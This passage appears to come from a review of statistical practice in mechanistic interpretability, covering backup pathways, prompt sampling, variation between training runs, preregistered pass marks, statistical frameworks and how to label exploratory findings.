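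An exact intervention can still have an ambiguous result. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare two experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after a permanent lesion of the same region. The brief silencing also disturbs regions downstream, which makes the silenced region seem more important to song than it is. Language models have a related problem. When researchers disable an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

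Neuroscientists already have a test for backup pathways. In mice preparing a movement, silencing one side of a motor area disrupted the activity there, but the activity soon recovered. When the researchers silenced both sides, it did not recover before the end of the waiting period. Either side could therefore maintain the movement plan and restore the other. Disabling two components of a network separately and then together would reveal redundant pathways in the same way.

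Interpretability also has an advantage in null models, because a researcher can build a network that lacks the claimed mechanism. In neuroscience, a resting brain scan is only an approximate null, since resting people still think. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore argues that interpretability is better placed than other sciences to find out which explanations its data can distinguish.

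Generalising from a sample of prompts is harder than generalising from a poll. A pollster can draw names from a list of voters, but there is no list of all the prompts a claim about "reasoning" covers. Benchmark problems are whatever their makers collected, and a hand-written scenario is one person's idea of a typical case. A confidence interval over such prompts describes what would happen with more prompts from the same makers. To generalise further, the researcher has to define a population of prompts and sample from it, for example using logs of real use, or repeat the study with prompts that other people wrote independently.

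### When is one network enough?

*Let's Play Again* (2019) uses the term "seeded model" for one particular trained network, and separates variation in that network's behaviour from variation between training runs. Whether variation between training runs matters depends on the claim. If a company wants to know whether the assistant it sells hides errors, that one network is the entire population, so variation between training runs adds no uncertainty. The company still needs many prompts, and it needs to repeat the study whenever it retrains the assistant, because retraining produces a different network.

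A claim about a training method needs several training runs. Suppose that preventing a model from writing plans lowers its success rate by 5 points, with a standard error of 1 point over prompts. Suppose also that the effect would vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error is then 1 point for this model but √(4² + 1²), or 4.1 points, for the method. Adding prompts can't bring the method's standard error below 4 points, and we can't detect the variation between runs with data from only one network. Testing eight separately trained networks on the same prompts would lower the standard error to √(4²/8 + 1²), or 1.7 points.

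Claims about models in general need evidence from different model families, because eight training runs of one method share their data and design. Checkpoints from a single run don't count as separate networks either. Treating them as separate is what ecologists would call temporal pseudoreplication, like treating samples taken from one spot on eight different days as samples from eight spots.

Few researchers can afford to train a large model eight times, but some small public models are available in several separately trained versions. The Pythia collection includes nine versions of its 70-million-parameter model. Researchers also have to decide what should recur across models. In the work that Hu and colleagues review, circuits often carried out the same algorithm at different model sizes and stages of training, although their components changed. Individual SAE features were similarly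 unstable across separately trained SAEs, but together the features covered much the same space of activations.

### Pass marks set in advance

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried to make an explanation fail or pass by numbers chosen before the analysis. He trained a network of 104,448 parameters to track nested brackets, wrote down what each part did, and set four pass marks:

| What he compared | Pass mark | First network | Four other networks |
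|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of explanation and network (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 3 of 4 passed |
| Their weights (largest mean squared error) | below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching a component | r above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Predicted and measured effects of removing a component | r above 0.99 | 0.9997 | 0.52 to 0.69 |

The first network missed the first threshold by a factor of 1.74, and McCann reports the miss instead of relaxing the threshold. He also says that the network's three other passes are uninformative. The explanation being tested was an annotated copy of the network, so the weights matched automatically, and the predicted effect of a component equals the measured effect by a mathematical identity.

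McCann had originally planned to use a different method, a common shortcut called attribution patching. It would have failed, because its correlations with the measured effects were between −0.63 and 0.59. Although he had set the pass mark in advance, he was still able to switch to a method that could not fail. He is open about this, but it shows that a plan has to fix the procedure as well as the pass mark. He also changed how he trained the networks, because the planned penalty on large weights would have made the first pass mark unreachable.

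The other four networks were the real test. Most matched the explanation in their behavior, but predictions about their components failed. The last two rows are identical for these networks because both used the same measurement, so they count as a single failure. The failure is clear even with only ten components, because the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.69 ends at about 0.92.

McCann then found that the networks' internal coordinates differ by something close to a random rotation. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations less accurately than a constant would. After he rotated the activations to match, it explained 97 to 99% of their variance, and 85 to 99% in the nine Pythia models. But an SAE for the small network also explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance, so the high percentages mainly show that the rotation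 aligned the overall shape of the data. Individual features still fired on rather different inputs. In Pythia, the correlation between a feature's firing in two networks averaged only 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation.

*A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (Bugaud, 2026) treats whole networks as the observations. In its Predict–Intervene–Validate pipeline, the researcher registers a prediction before generating the test data and checks it on unseen networks, then alters the proposed mechanism with suitable controls, and finally tests the claim under new conditions without readjusting any settings.

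He applied it to small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, and to dimensions of their internal state that don't vary with the input. The registered prediction had an AUROC of 0.97 on 300 newly trained networks. It flagged 92% of the real cases, and 97.8% of the cases it flagged were correct. Altering the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. The pipeline also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses. This is perhaps the best argument for it, since a less strict procedure might have let several through.

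The published p-values, below 10⁻⁴² and 10⁻⁷¹, are less informative than the counts. If the 393 cases are independent, the true rate is probably above 99%. The main drawback is having to train 300 networks, which is practical only for very small ones. With a large model, a researcher can still register predictions and test them on unseen prompts, but the conclusion then applies only to that model. Registration also doesn't make a test sensitive, and Bulut's preregistered comparison had only 33 held-out attempts.

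### Which statistical framework fits?

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network that answers a declared set of questions, such as what the model would output if a certain head were switched off. The researcher states the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. Which explanation fits best is then a matter of fact, and if several fit equally well, the researcher reports them all. This would resolve some apparent contradictions about circuits, because zeroing activations and replacing them with activations from another sentence answer different questions.

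The framework is harder to apply to broad claims about reasoning, because it needs a fixed distribution of inputs. There is also no agreed measure of error. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or generalisable. It suggests a measure, similar to R² in regression, of how much of a model's behaviour a circuit accounts for.

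*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a summary of a complicated function, much as an average summarises a dataset. A summary is useful only if people know which everyday question it answers. Methods that score the importance of input features give very different scores, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. People misread even the p-value, which has a clear meaning.

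The three measures of sentence importance in *Thought Anchors* agree only weakly, so "importance" in general has no settled meaning. But counterfactual importance has a definite meaning. It is how much the distribution of answers would change if the model had written something different at a given point. A paper can avoid most of the confusion by stating exactly what it measures. Méloux and colleagues object that descriptive summaries can't support claims about what a component *does*, because those claims require interventions. That is right for circuits, but counterfactual importance already includes an intervention on the text.

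Bogdan's preferred simple tests on independent averages are enough for most pooled rollouts. They work less well when twelve models answer the same problems, because averaging over one source of variation hides it. They also can't establish whether the averaged number measures the right thing.

Bogdan thinks Bayesian methods usually make a paper harder to read for little gain. Their advantage is clearest when there are competing explanations. Take the two-pathway network from *Dead Salmons*, in which A or B alone can produce the output. Suppose a researcher who prefers small circuits starts by giving {A} and {B} a probability of 40% each and {A, B} 20%. Ordinary runs fit all three equally well, so the probabilities don't change, which correctly reflects that these data can't distinguish the explanations. Switching off A leaves the output intact and rules out {A}, so {B} rises to 67% and {A,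 B} to 33%. Switching off B then rules out {B}, leaving only {A, B}. The starting probabilities favored the wrong explanations until the interventions ruled them out, so a Bayesian paper should show how its conclusion changes with other starting probabilities. Bayesian models are also worth using when there are only a few prompts, as Bowyer and colleagues' simulations suggested.

Some researchers prefer to judge an explanation by what it can predict. *AlgZoo* presents a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters, trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Running a network on random inputs gives an estimate of properties such as its accuracy. *AlgZoo* sets the goal of deriving an equally accurate estimate from the network's mechanism with the same amount of computing. It rates achieving this as a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks, including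 one with only 432 parameters. Explanations of language models cannot yet be held to this standard, but weaker tests are practical, such as predicting from a partial trace how often a model will succeed.

Usefulness on a task is an even weaker test, because a probe that only detects hard questions can pass it. *Dead Salmons* adds that a usefulness score without a null model or an error estimate can be as misleading as any other score.

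A last group expects better methods to solve these problems without more statistics. McCann's experience partly supports them, since no amount of data would have made attribution patching work on his networks. However, he discovered the fault by calculating the correlation between predicted and measured effects. Méloux and colleagues also point out that many of the improved methods so far, such as adding random baselines, are themselves statistical.

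### Exploratory work

Most findings begin with someone reading traces and noticing something. *Dead Salmons* exempts such work from its requirements because the work is meant to produce hypotheses. Requiring a preregistered test for every observation would discourage people from looking, or tempt them to write the plan afterwards. McCann, for example, had not planned to look for a rotation. He did so because the predictions about components had failed, and then checked the finding on the Pythia models.

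In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) say they think interpretability researchers now have enough experience to start setting standards, though they agree that a young field benefits from free exploration. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found both partly correct and traced the conflict to differences in method. Lan and colleagues propose minimal guidelines that researchers can revise and a public place for replications and negative results. They warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality.

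The exemption should end when someone relies on the finding. If a developer cites a pattern from 20 traces as a reason to release a model, the pattern needs a test on new prompts, whatever the original paper called it.

Researchers can clearly label a study as exploratory with little effort. They can state how many traces they read or how many features they scanned, which prompts they used to form the hypothesis, and what result on new prompts would count against it. They can also leave out p-values for patterns they found by looking, and report those patterns in the past tense. For example, they can accurately write "In 20 traces from ten problems, sentences that stated plans had the largest average effect," but they need a second set of problems to claim that "plans steer the model's reasoning."
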